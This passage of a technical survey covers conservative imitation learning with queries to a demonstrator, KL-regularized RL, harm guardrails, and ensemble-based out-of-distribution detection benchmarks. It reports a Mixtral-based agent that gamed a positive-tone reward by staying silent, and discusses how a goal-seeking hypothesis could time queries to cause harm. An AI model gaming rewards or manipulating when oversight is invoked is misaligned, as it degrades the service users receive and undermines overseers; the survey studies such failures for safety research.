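where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. With α = 0.1 the top set contains two models, because 0.09 falls just short of 0.1 × 0.99. With α = 0.05 it contains three. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

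For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. It acts with these probabilities, and queries the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over:

probability of choosing action a unaided = minimum of π(a | history) over the top set

query probability θ = 1 − sum of these minimums

Suppose the top set has two models, which predict (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) over two actions. The minimums are 0.6 and 0.3. The imitator therefore chooses the first action 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and queries the remaining 10% of the time.

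For two models, θ equals the total variation distance between their predictions. With more models, it is at least as large as the distance between any pair. The imitator therefore uses a disagreement score directly as its probability of asking, without a threshold. If every model predicts (0.5, 0.5), θ is zero and the imitator chooses between the two actions with equal probability, as the demonstrator would. EnsembleDAgger, a related practical method, hands control to the demonstrator when the neural networks in an ensemble disagree too much.

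Taking the minimum makes the imitator cautious. As long as the top set contains the true model, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to choose it. The imitator therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

### Guarantees on coverage, queries and rare events

The first theorem concerns coverage. Write w* for the true model's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that

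probability that the true model is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w*

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the reason by analogy with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding a share, its price does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever rises tenfold is at most one in ten. The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight also does not rise on average. The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls from w* to below α, which multiplies the reciprocal by more than w*/α. The chance of this ever happening is at most α/w*.

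The second theorem limits queries. If there are |A| possible actions and θₜ is the query probability at step t, then

expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w* + 12)

Since the sum runs over infinitely many steps, the query probability must tend to zero, but queries may never stop. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps.

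The proof starts with a learner that sees the demonstrator's action at every step. For this learner, a weighted mixture of the highest-ranked models converges to the truth. Every model in the top set makes up at least a share α of such a mixture, so no model in the set can keep differing from the truth. This limits the sum of θₜ². The real imitator sees the demonstrator's action only with probability θₜ, so its bound is on the sum of θₜ³ instead. If the true model stays in the top set, the same bound divided by 1 − α/w* also limits the summed cubes of the gap between the imitator's unaided action probabilities and the demonstrator's.

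The third theorem concerns events such as a crash. It also assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. If the true model is in the top set, the total probability of an action, whether the imitator takes it unaided or after a query, is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. In the two-model case, suppose the demonstrator's real probabilities are (0.6, 0.4). The imitator takes the first action unaided with probability 0.6 and queries with probability 0.1, so the action's total probability is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.66. These small excesses can compound over a long run, so the guarantee for events is weaker than the one for single actions.

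Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. Let s be the right-hand side of the query bound, and let R = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

t²s / (ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3)))³

This bound tends to zero as p does, so unlikely events stay unlikely, but it shrinks only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. Once p is tiny, halving the bound takes about 26% more zeros after the decimal point in p. An advantage over most imitation theory is that the theorem doesn't assume any upper limit on how bad the event is.

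### A travel agency with half a million demonstrator models

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agency that has three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator sends the booking team four yes-or-no requirements: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each client, the demonstrator answers "yes" to each requirement with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four requirements give 12 probabilities to learn, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrator models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set does.

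With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. On average, three in eight steps involve a client, so the imitator made a query for about 4% of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the probability of one combination of requirements for the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across plausible models, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

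The query theorem does not explain this result. There are 17 actions, namely 16 combinations of requirements and doing nothing. With a uniform prior, w* = 1/531,441, and the bound is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

An imitator that queried at every step would have a sum of only 32,768. Raising α doesn't make the query bound informative, because the coverage theorem is informative only if α is below w*, and even at α = w* the query bound is about 3 × 10²⁵. The problem carries over to the theorem on unlikely events, which is informative over the whole run only if p is below about e raised to the power −6 × 10¹⁹. The coverage theorem is more informative, since it limits the chance of ever losing the true model to about 5 in a billion.

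The query count is probably low because these models are easy to tell apart. Suppose a requirement's true probability is 2/3 and a rival model puts it at 1/3. Each query doubles or halves the odds between the two models, and on average the odds shift toward the true one by a third of a doubling. Reducing the rival's weight from equality to 10⁻¹⁴ takes 46.5 doublings, or about 140 queries. Each query covers all four of a client's requirements at once, so three clients need roughly 420 queries, which is close to the number observed. By this estimate, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while the theorem's bound grows with the cube of 1/α.

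Models with more similar predictions would take more queries to tell apart. Separating the earlier predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) at the same α would take about 1,500 queries, or about 15,000 steps at a query rate of 10% per step.

### Realizability, the choice of α, and computation

All the theorems assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption often can't be met when the demonstrator is a real person. They think that if the closest available model rarely produced a disaster, the imitator might rarely produce one too, but they do not prove this.

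Demski (2021), in the LessWrong post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, doubts that the assumption is realistic even in spirit. A good but imperfect model can have a run of bad luck and be displaced by models that happened to predict better. The remaining models could then agree on a wrong answer. Demski also estimates, using deliberately low figures for the complexity of a brain, that exactly copying one person's behaviour might require searching 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses.

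The engineer must also set α below w* without knowing w*. The query bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w*, so halving the true model's prior weight can multiply the bound by 16. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act for the first N steps, then using the posterior as the new prior. This works well if many wrong models make early errors, but does little if each errs at a different step, because the data then rule them out one at a time.

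Computing the posterior is practical in the travel agency because the 12 probabilities can be learned separately, but it is hopeless for a list of all computer programs. An engineer could train many neural networks and treat them as the plausible models, but Demski objected that 100 networks would take 100 times as much compute as one. Repeated runs of the same training method are also likely to share their faults. Cohen replied that any ideal search for the best hypothesis already compares the rivals, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra compute. Demski answered that deep learning avoids this comparison by adjusting one hypothesis at a time. Demski's description fits ordinary deep ensembles better than Cohen's does, since engineers train each member separately and have no posterior weights to rank them by.

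### Whether a bad hypothesis can choose when the system asks

A bad model in the top set cannot make the imitator take an action that the true model excludes, but it can cause a query by disagreeing. Demski considers this the objection most likely to be fatal. A hypothesis might itself be a goal-seeking program that predicts accurately until a query would serve its goal. It might then force a query when the human would respond poorly, such as when a self-driving car hands over control in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre. The request itself might also have harmful effects. Waiting in a safe setting until learning finishes does not solve the problem, because if hypotheses can be any program up to a given length, the best available limit on the waiting time grows faster than any computable function.

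In the comments, Cohen replied that the imitator learns what the demonstrator does when queried. If a startled driver would crash, all the accurate models predict a crash, and the imitator crashes whether or not it queries, so the timing of the query is not the cause. To imitate an alert driver instead, the system could warn the driver a few seconds before each handover. Cohen also argued that a hypothesis that errs on purpose is dropped once the demonstrator's action reveals the error. The timing of one query among several hundred thousand steps carries about 20 bits of information, which Cohen thought too little to cause a catastrophe. Demski still maintained that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel.

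Cohen's first argument is sound for the action taken, since on a query that action comes from the demonstrator, but it does not cover side effects of the request. The second argument is too strong for the published algorithm, where one error need not remove a model. Suppose a bad model assigns 99% probability to an action that the demonstrator never takes, and divides the other 1% as the true model would. It causes a query with probability 0.99, and each query cuts its weight relative to the true model by a factor of 100. If the two models start with equal weight and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the bad model can cause seven queries before it leaves the top set. A very small α helps keep the true model in the top set, but it also gives bad models more chances to determine when queries happen.

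### From "wouldn't do" to "mightn't do"

The minimum over plausible models has another use in reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Rewards rarely capture everything designers want, so designers often penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)), where π is the agent's policy and β is the trusted one. It is infinite if the agent takes any action that has zero probability under β. For language models, β is usually a network trained to predict human text.

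Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty is unreliable when β only imitates the trusted person. Suppose that person would never take action X, but β averages two equally weighted plausible models that give X probabilities of 0 and 0.02. β then gives X a probability of 0.01, so an agent that is certain to take X has a divergence from β of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. This is within a budget of 10, even though the agent's divergence from the person's real policy is infinite.

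They prove that more data barely helps an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that considers every computable model and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. For any model that fits the data, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that maximise the agent's reward. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the modified model keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, because no data from before the event can separate them. After the event, the agent can follow the modified model indefinitely with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats. Training data can rule out only the modified models whose event has already happened. As data accumulate, the simplest event still to come grows more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

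Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. With a total KL budget of 20 per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and the scoring model gave empty replies 0.5. With a budget of 10, it did this less consistently. Another language model judged the original model's teaching better than the budget-10 agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the budget-20 agent's in 88.7%. A budget of 10 allows a behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and real teachers probably ignore their students less often than that. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple, unhuman behaviour with little KL divergence from the base model. It does not test whether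 the best-rewarded policies are generally simple.

The proposed remedy replaces the average with the minimum over the top set. In the example with action X, the minimum is zero, so no finite KL budget permits X. If the true model is in the top set, the minimum never exceeds the person's real probability, so any policy within a given KL budget of the minimum is within the same budget of the person's real policy. This changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". If the plausible models disagree completely, every minimum is zero, so the agent must be able to ask for help instead of acting.

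Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale, so nobody has tested the remedy experimentally. An ensemble could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible. They would first want a strong argument that its members include every relevant kind of plausible model.

### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues apply the same top set to theories of the world. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the highest prediction in the top set exceeds a limit. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds this highest prediction. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the theories in the top set predict harm with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3. The guardrail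 blocks the action because 0.3 exceeds the limit, whereas a guardrail that used a weighted average might allow it if the first two theories had most of the weight.

They tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible reward rules. If a reward was too high, the machine exploded and the episode ended. Over 10,000 episodes with α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. An α near one allowed frequent explosions. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, so the test shows no clear practical gain from the worst-case rule over the average. With a uniform prior, the theorem is informative only for α below 1/1,024, at the cautious end of the range.

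An imitator needs only a demonstrator, whereas this guardrail also needs a definition of harm and data about it. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including excessive caution, the computation needed to find the most pessimistic plausible theory, and errors in the neural networks that would estimate it.

### Asking when an input is far from past queries

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a posterior. At each step their learner sees an input and either acts or queries a demonstrator, whom they call a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the probability of surviving T steps is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes them. Its regret is the demonstrator's survival probability minus its own. The goal is for both the regret and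 the proportion of steps with queries to tend to zero as T grows.

Without some restriction on the demonstrator, a learner that rarely queries cannot be guaranteed to survive nearly as often as the demonstrator. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and makes one of two actions safe in each, with no connection between sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and very few sections contain a query. The learner must guess in the others and is wrong half the time. If a wrong guess reduces the chance of survival by 0.000025 on average, the learner survives with probability e^−12.5, about 4 in a million, while a demonstrator who knows the safe actions always survives.

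The positive result assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One version requires finite VC dimension and inputs that an adversary cannot concentrate too narrowly. The other allows any inputs but requires finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. Both also assume local generalization, which means that if the imitator takes the demonstrator's action for input x′ when the input is x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L‖x − x′‖, for some constant L.

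The learner runs Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives less weight to policies that contradict the demonstrator, and queries the demonstrator at random to obtain feedback. Before acting, it also finds the nearest stored input at which the demonstrator chose the proposed action, and queries if that input is too far away. The total loss from mistakes tends to zero because Hedge limits their number and the distance check limits the loss from each.

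For inputs with n dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the query growth to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), but regret falls slightly more slowly. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the two query expressions are about 720,000 and 530,000. So unless the input has very few dimensions, these bounds guarantee that queries become rare only over extremely long runs.

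The later paper also covers reward, comparing the learner's total with what the demonstrator would have earned from the same starting state, so a learner that wrecks its only car gets no credit for behaving well afterwards. The earlier guarantee holds whatever the true survival chances are, because the learner never sees them. Plaut and colleagues can therefore substitute the probabilities of moving between states for these chances, and show that the learner's reward per step approaches the demonstrator's even when some moves are irreversible and there are infinitely many states.

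Both algorithms use distance between inputs, rather than disagreement between policies, to determine when to ask for help. The engineer therefore needs a representation in which nearby inputs carry similar risks. If a spot on an X-ray becomes dangerous at exactly 3 mm, its raw size is a poor choice, since 3.0 and 3.1 mm are close. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an OOD detector's score could serve as the distance. The theorem thus assumes reliable detection, whereas Cohen's imitator gets its signal from the models themselves but needs the right model among them. Plaut's group has also tried asking for help in the video game CoinRun.

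All these methods except the harm guardrail rely on someone who can answer in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces that person with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Its learner still reaches the best possible performance in the limit, but under stronger assumptions than when a demonstrator is available.

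## Benchmarks of independently trained ensembles against other detectors

Most engineers who want an uncertainty estimate train a few neural networks from different random seeds. They don't search for damaging disagreements, as Rejectron does, or weight every model on a list, as Cohen's imitator does. No theorem guarantees that independently trained networks will disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence for using them comes from experiments, mostly with photographs.

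### Deep ensembles and their early record

The standard method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). It trains five networks on the full training set, varying only the random seed, and averages their predicted probabilities. The training loss must be a proper scoring rule, such as the usual logarithmic loss, so that predicting the true probabilities minimises it on average.

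Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on its own resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, but performance fell. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. The extra variety is also less necessary for neural networks, because training from different starting weights can already produce different solutions.

At the time, the leading alternative was the Bayesian neural network, which estimates a probability distribution over a network's weights. Calculating this distribution exactly is intractable, and approximating it requires substantial changes to training. Deep ensembles needed few changes, could train in parallel, and did as well as the approximations or better. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also argue that Bayesian averaging gradually selects one model and assumes that the true model is among the candidates (realizability),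 while an ensemble combines models and can help even when none of them is true.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout, several Bayesian approximations and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. They trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They measured accuracy and calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence.

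Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Ensembles were the most accurate throughout, and at the stronger distortions they were also the best calibrated. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration worsened sharply under heavy distortion. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. Ensembles improved as they grew to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the gain.

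Good calibration under distortion does not show that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs, because the averaged prediction can become less confident when every member does, even if the members all agree. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most methods, when trained on handwritten digits, made confident predictions on images that were not digits.

### Disagreement against entropy and energy

Xia and Bouganis tested disagreement as a detector in its own right. They trained five ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer image network, on the 200 ImageNet classes that make up ImageNet-200. Averaging the five reduced the error rate from 19.0% to 16.3%. They then scored images from nine OOD sets:

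- ImageNet classes similar to the 200 in training (Near-ImageNet-200)
- objects from two other photograph collections (Caltech-45 and Openimage-O)
- iNaturalist, which consists of plants and animals
- textures
- microscope images of colorectal tissue
- colonoscopy frames
- random noise
- ImageNet-O, whose images a trained ResNet had confidently misclassified

| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | FPR@95 on iNaturalist |
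|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | 0.845 | 66.55% | 60.83% |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.12% | 59.22% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.71% | 46.18% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 0.882 | 57.97% | 57.19% |
| Average entropy of the members | 5 | 0.881 | 57.48% | 52.31% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.84% | 90.05% |
| Average energy of the members | 5 | 0.902 | 43.38% | 40.14% |

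Mutual information, the only pure disagreement score in the comparison, did worse than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth of the compute. Xia and Bouganis do not state which class counts as positive in FPR@95. If it is the in-distribution class, a mutual-information threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 90% of the iNaturalist images. The gap in mean AUROC is much smaller, 0.835 against 0.860. On this reading, disagreement ranks most pairs of images correctly, but the ensemble disagrees more on a small group of in-distribution images than on most OOD images, so a threshold that accepts that group accepts nearly every image.

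No score did well on Near-ImageNet-200, where FPR@95 ranged from 80% to 84%. Single-network energy had a lower AUROC there than single-network entropy (0.760 versus 0.782), so its large average advantage comes from images that are easier to tell apart. The study tested only one architecture and one ensemble of five networks, so it doesn't show how much the ensemble results would vary with other seeds.

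### Why unsure members score low on disagreement

Mutual information is limited when each member is unsure on its own. Suppose two members classify a photograph of an unknown plant, and each spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, eight of which they share. The members' average entropy is 2.30 and the entropy of their averaged prediction is 2.44, so the mutual information is only 0.14.

Suppose that on an ordinary photograph of a dog, the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) over two familiar breeds. The total entropy is just 0.67, but the mutual information is 0.21. A disagreement score therefore ranks the dog as less familiar than the plant, while entropy correctly ranks the plant as less familiar by a wide margin.

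As with the plant, most of the OOD images in the benchmark left the ensemble members unsure. Among images with the same average entropy, familiar and OOD images had almost the same range of mutual information, except that textures scored slightly higher. Mutual information also varied much less than average entropy, so adding the two to get the entropy of the averaged prediction gave a score that performed almost identically to average entropy alone.

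The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually confident on these images, which allowed their predictions to disagree. They cite a similar finding in machine translation, where disagreement exposed inputs that the models had confidently copied instead of translating.

This exception matters for safety because a single network's entropy misses confident errors. But it probably overstates the benefit on ordinary data. ImageNet-O was built from images on which a ResNet was confident, which handicaps any score based on confidence.

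### Ensembles as averaged detectors

If disagreement adds so little, something else must explain why the ensemble outperforms a single network. Xia and Bouganis treat OOD detection as classifying inputs as familiar or unfamiliar, with each member's entropy acting as one classifier. One network may have high entropy on an orchid and low entropy on a moth, while another has the reverse. Averaging their scores lets one network's correct score compensate for the other's mistake.

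In their formal argument, they rescale each member's score into a probability that the input is OOD. The logarithmic loss of the averaged probability cannot exceed the members' average loss, because the negative logarithm is convex. If two members give an OOD image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The inequality does not guarantee that the average beats the best member, or that FPR@95 improves.

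On this account, diversity still matters because the members make different detection errors, but the system never needs to compute how much they disagree. Averaging should also improve other single-network scores, and it did improve energy. Replacing entropy with energy in one network lowered mean FPR@95 by 14.4 percentage points with no further training, while training four more networks and averaging their energies lowered it by another 4.3 points.

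### Training large networks to be more diverse

An engineer might still hope that more diverse members would make a better ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. They start from an identity:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

Here diversity is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction, and it is zero when all members predict the same thing. More diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' average loss rises by less than the diversity does.

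Abe and colleagues changed the training objective in four ways to encourage or discourage diversity, one of which used the members' mutual information on the training inputs. Encouraging diversity improved ensembles of small networks such as ResNet-8, as it does with decision trees. But encouraging diversity consistently harmed ensembles of larger networks such as ResNet-18, while discouraging it was harmless or slightly helpful.

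Their explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct on most inputs. If five members each give the true class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.01. Probabilities cannot go much above 0.99, so the members can differ appreciably only if some get worse. If one member's probability drops to 0.5, diversity rises from 0 to 0.03, but the average member's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.15 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

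Combining members with different architectures can also provide diversity without that sacrifice. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 further ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing architectures gave slightly better results than repeating one. Switching to more powerful networks gave much larger gains, even though those networks disagreed less.

These findings are about predictions on labelled images. An image outside every known class has no correct label, so the identity does not apply to it, and an ensemble could lose accuracy while becoming a better detector. The training changes also acted on familiar inputs, where the members of a useful detector should agree. Objectives that reward disagreement only on other, unlabelled inputs are a separate case.

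### Ensembles built from one network

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, measured the effect of diversity on detection. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and attached 32 small classifiers, called heads, to its features, so that one pass through the network produces 32 predictions. Heads that share features tend to converge on nearly the same function, so the researchers penalized correlation between the heads' internal activations. They scored inputs by mutual information.

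Without the penalty, the heads' disagreement had an AUROC of 0.725 on near-OOD images and 0.758 on far-OOD ones. The penalty raised these to 0.858 and 0.912 without changing accuracy. Diversity therefore helps detection when the members would otherwise be near-copies. Making the penalty eight times stronger increased diversity further but reduced AUROC to 0.765 and 0.833.

Even at their best setting, the 32 heads only matched the maximum softmax probability of the same network, which scored 0.859 and 0.909. A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), which measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the closest training images, outperformed both, scoring 0.887 and 0.934.

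In another experiment, Gillis and colleagues trained small networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as near-OOD inputs and SVHN house numbers as far-OOD inputs. Mutual information among ten independent networks detected the near-OOD classes with an AUROC of 0.666, better than the 0.623 for a single network's top probability. On the house numbers it did worse than the single network, with 0.672 against 0.723. One would expect the opposite if disagreement simply grew with distance from the training data, although these classifiers were weak, with an accuracy of 81%.

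BatchEnsemble is an older way to save computation. Its members share one weight matrix in each layer, and each member scales the matrix's rows and columns by its own factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four independent members need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1.008 million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, and measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a close relative of mutual information.

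| Method | AUROC on SVHN | FPR@95 on SVHN | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.893 | 31.8% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.884 | 32.4% | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 | 19.9% | 0.037 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.888 | 29.7% | 0.002 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble performed like a single network, and in a smaller test on handwritten digits its members were nearly identical in both weights and predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that the original BatchEnsemble experiments, which had better results, used larger networks and longer training.

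On this pair of data sets, the deep ensemble behaved as expected, with average disagreement more than seven times as high on house numbers as on familiar images. Disagreement also reached 0.176 on heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images. These would be false alarms in a detector of new classes, but they are useful warnings for a system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong, because the ensemble classified only 57.5% of the distorted images correctly.

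Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, creates members from a network that has already finished training:

1. Add a random change to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Refit the next layer, by least squares, so that its outputs on a sample of training images stay as close as possible to the originals.
3. Repeat with new random changes to produce more members.

Each member then behaves almost like the original network on familiar inputs, but the repair may not carry over to other inputs, where the members can differ. On ImageNet, the repair raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.844 with the random changes alone to 0.879.

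Perturb and Correct saves time during training. Quint's CIFAR-10 network took 8,010 seconds to train, and building the ensemble added about 100 seconds at most. Training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds, or more than four days. The finished ensembles run at about the same speed, taking 7.5 milliseconds per image for Perturb and Correct and 7.3 for a deep ensemble of equal size.

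Perturb and Correct was also slightly better than a deep ensemble of five at detecting OOD images on CIFAR-10, with an FPR@95 of 33.1% on near-OOD images against 40.4% for the deep ensemble. But its score on images is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so the result does not show that disagreement alone would do as well. Quint also warns that a shift does not always make the members disagree. In tests on predicting the motion of simulated robots, the method's uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.998 for a four-legged robot but 0.343, worse than guessing, for a humanoid.

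### Strong detectors that need only one network

Single-network detectors have also improved. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) scores a new image by how much it would increase the variety of the training images in each class. The method scales every image's features to the same length and finds the main direction that the features of each class share. An image scores as more novel when its features point away from that direction, because adding it would make the class more varied. The final score gives more weight to classes with higher predicted probability.

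Quint used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, and Pasarkar and Dieng used it with the same OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. AUROC is safer than FPR@95 for comparing the two studies' results because, unlike FPR@95, it does not depend on which class counts as positive.

| Detector | Networks trained | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Tested by |
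|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | 0.880 | 0.907 | Pasarkar and Dieng |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 0.880 | 0.933 | Quint |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.906 | 0.930 | Pasarkar and Dieng |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 1 | 0.912 | 0.941 | Pasarkar and Dieng |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.911 | 0.946 | Quint |
| Perturb and Correct | 1 | 0.916 | 0.951 | Quint |

The two papers used different trained networks, so gaps of a percentage point or less between their results mean little. Even so, five times the training gave no clear advantage in detection over the best score from one network. It did improve classification accuracy. Quint's deep ensemble classified 96.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 95.7% for single networks.

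On ImageNet, the single-network scores perform better. With the ViT-B/16 vision transformer, Quint's method had an AUROC of 0.765 on near-OOD images and 0.879 on far-OOD images, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.788 and 0.926. Averaged over the same five OOD sets, Perturb and Correct had an AUROC of 0.833, and the Vendi Novelty Score had 0.875 on the same architecture.

The Vendi score is also fast to compute. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including running the network, compared with 0.59 for the fastest detectors. An improved version of Mahalanobis distance, the second most accurate detector in that comparison, took 65 milliseconds. Five ResNet-50s run one after another would take about 3 milliseconds. The Vendi score needs some training data to fit, but 1% of the data was enough to match the result from using all of it.

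Other comparisons between ensembles and single-network methods have mixed results. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports that MoDEX, a single-network method, scored 91.6 on SVHN against 84.8 for an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and tied with the ensemble on CIFAR-100. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports that its own single-network method scored lower on SVHN than CreWra, an ensemble method that represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. The single-network method scored 0.885, while CreWra scored 0.943 with five networks and 0.953 with ten.

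An ensemble can also combine detectors instead of networks. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) multiplies several scores computed from one network, some based on its logits and some on its features. It combines them because individual detectors can be unreliable. ASH-S, which prunes and rescales a network's features, was the best single detector on one ImageNet classifier, with a mean FPR@95 of 33.2%, but its FPR@95 on a vision transformer was 93.8%. The combined score had the lowest mean FPR@95 on both, at 27.6% and 26.1%, though the best single detector on the transformer was only one percentage point behind.

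One factor in Rakotoarivony's product checks for disagreement within a single network. It compares the class with the highest logit to the class whose average features are closest to the image's. On the vision transformer, the two classes matched for 90% of ImageNet images but only 43% to 66% of images in the four OOD sets. Adding this check to the feature-distance score lowered its mean FPR@95 slightly, from 33.5% to 32.2%, without requiring a second network.

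## Experiments with classifiers trained to disagree on unlabelled data

Abe and colleagues made large networks worse by rewarding disagreement on familiar images. An engineer can instead reward disagreement only on unlabelled inputs that may be unfamiliar, while training every member to label familiar images correctly. The members then no longer differ only by chance, but the engineer has to find suitable unlabelled inputs.

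### Why separately trained networks choose the same feature

When several patterns fit the labels, gradient-based training tends to find the simplest one, a tendency called simplicity bias. This often helps, because simple rules tend to carry over to new data, but the bias can be extreme. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which networks used only the easiest feature even though a harder one predicted the label equally well or better.

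Pagliardini and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour, such as pink for 1 and orange for 5. Colour and shape then predicted the label equally well. A normally trained network learned to classify by colour alone, so on test digits with random colours it was right 12.3% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Networks trained from different seeds would therefore all classify a pink 5 as a 1, just as all ten networks in the pneumonia example relied on the scanner's mark.

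### Penalizing agreement

The method that Pagliardini and colleagues propose is D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. Its derivation starts from an ordinary trained model h₁ whose error on OOD inputs is unknown because those inputs have no labels. Let F be the set of models that fit the training data as well as possible, and let L(h, h′) be the average loss on OOD inputs when h′ supplies the labels. Suppose that at least one model in F is also correct on the OOD inputs, which is a form of realizability. If f is the true rule, then

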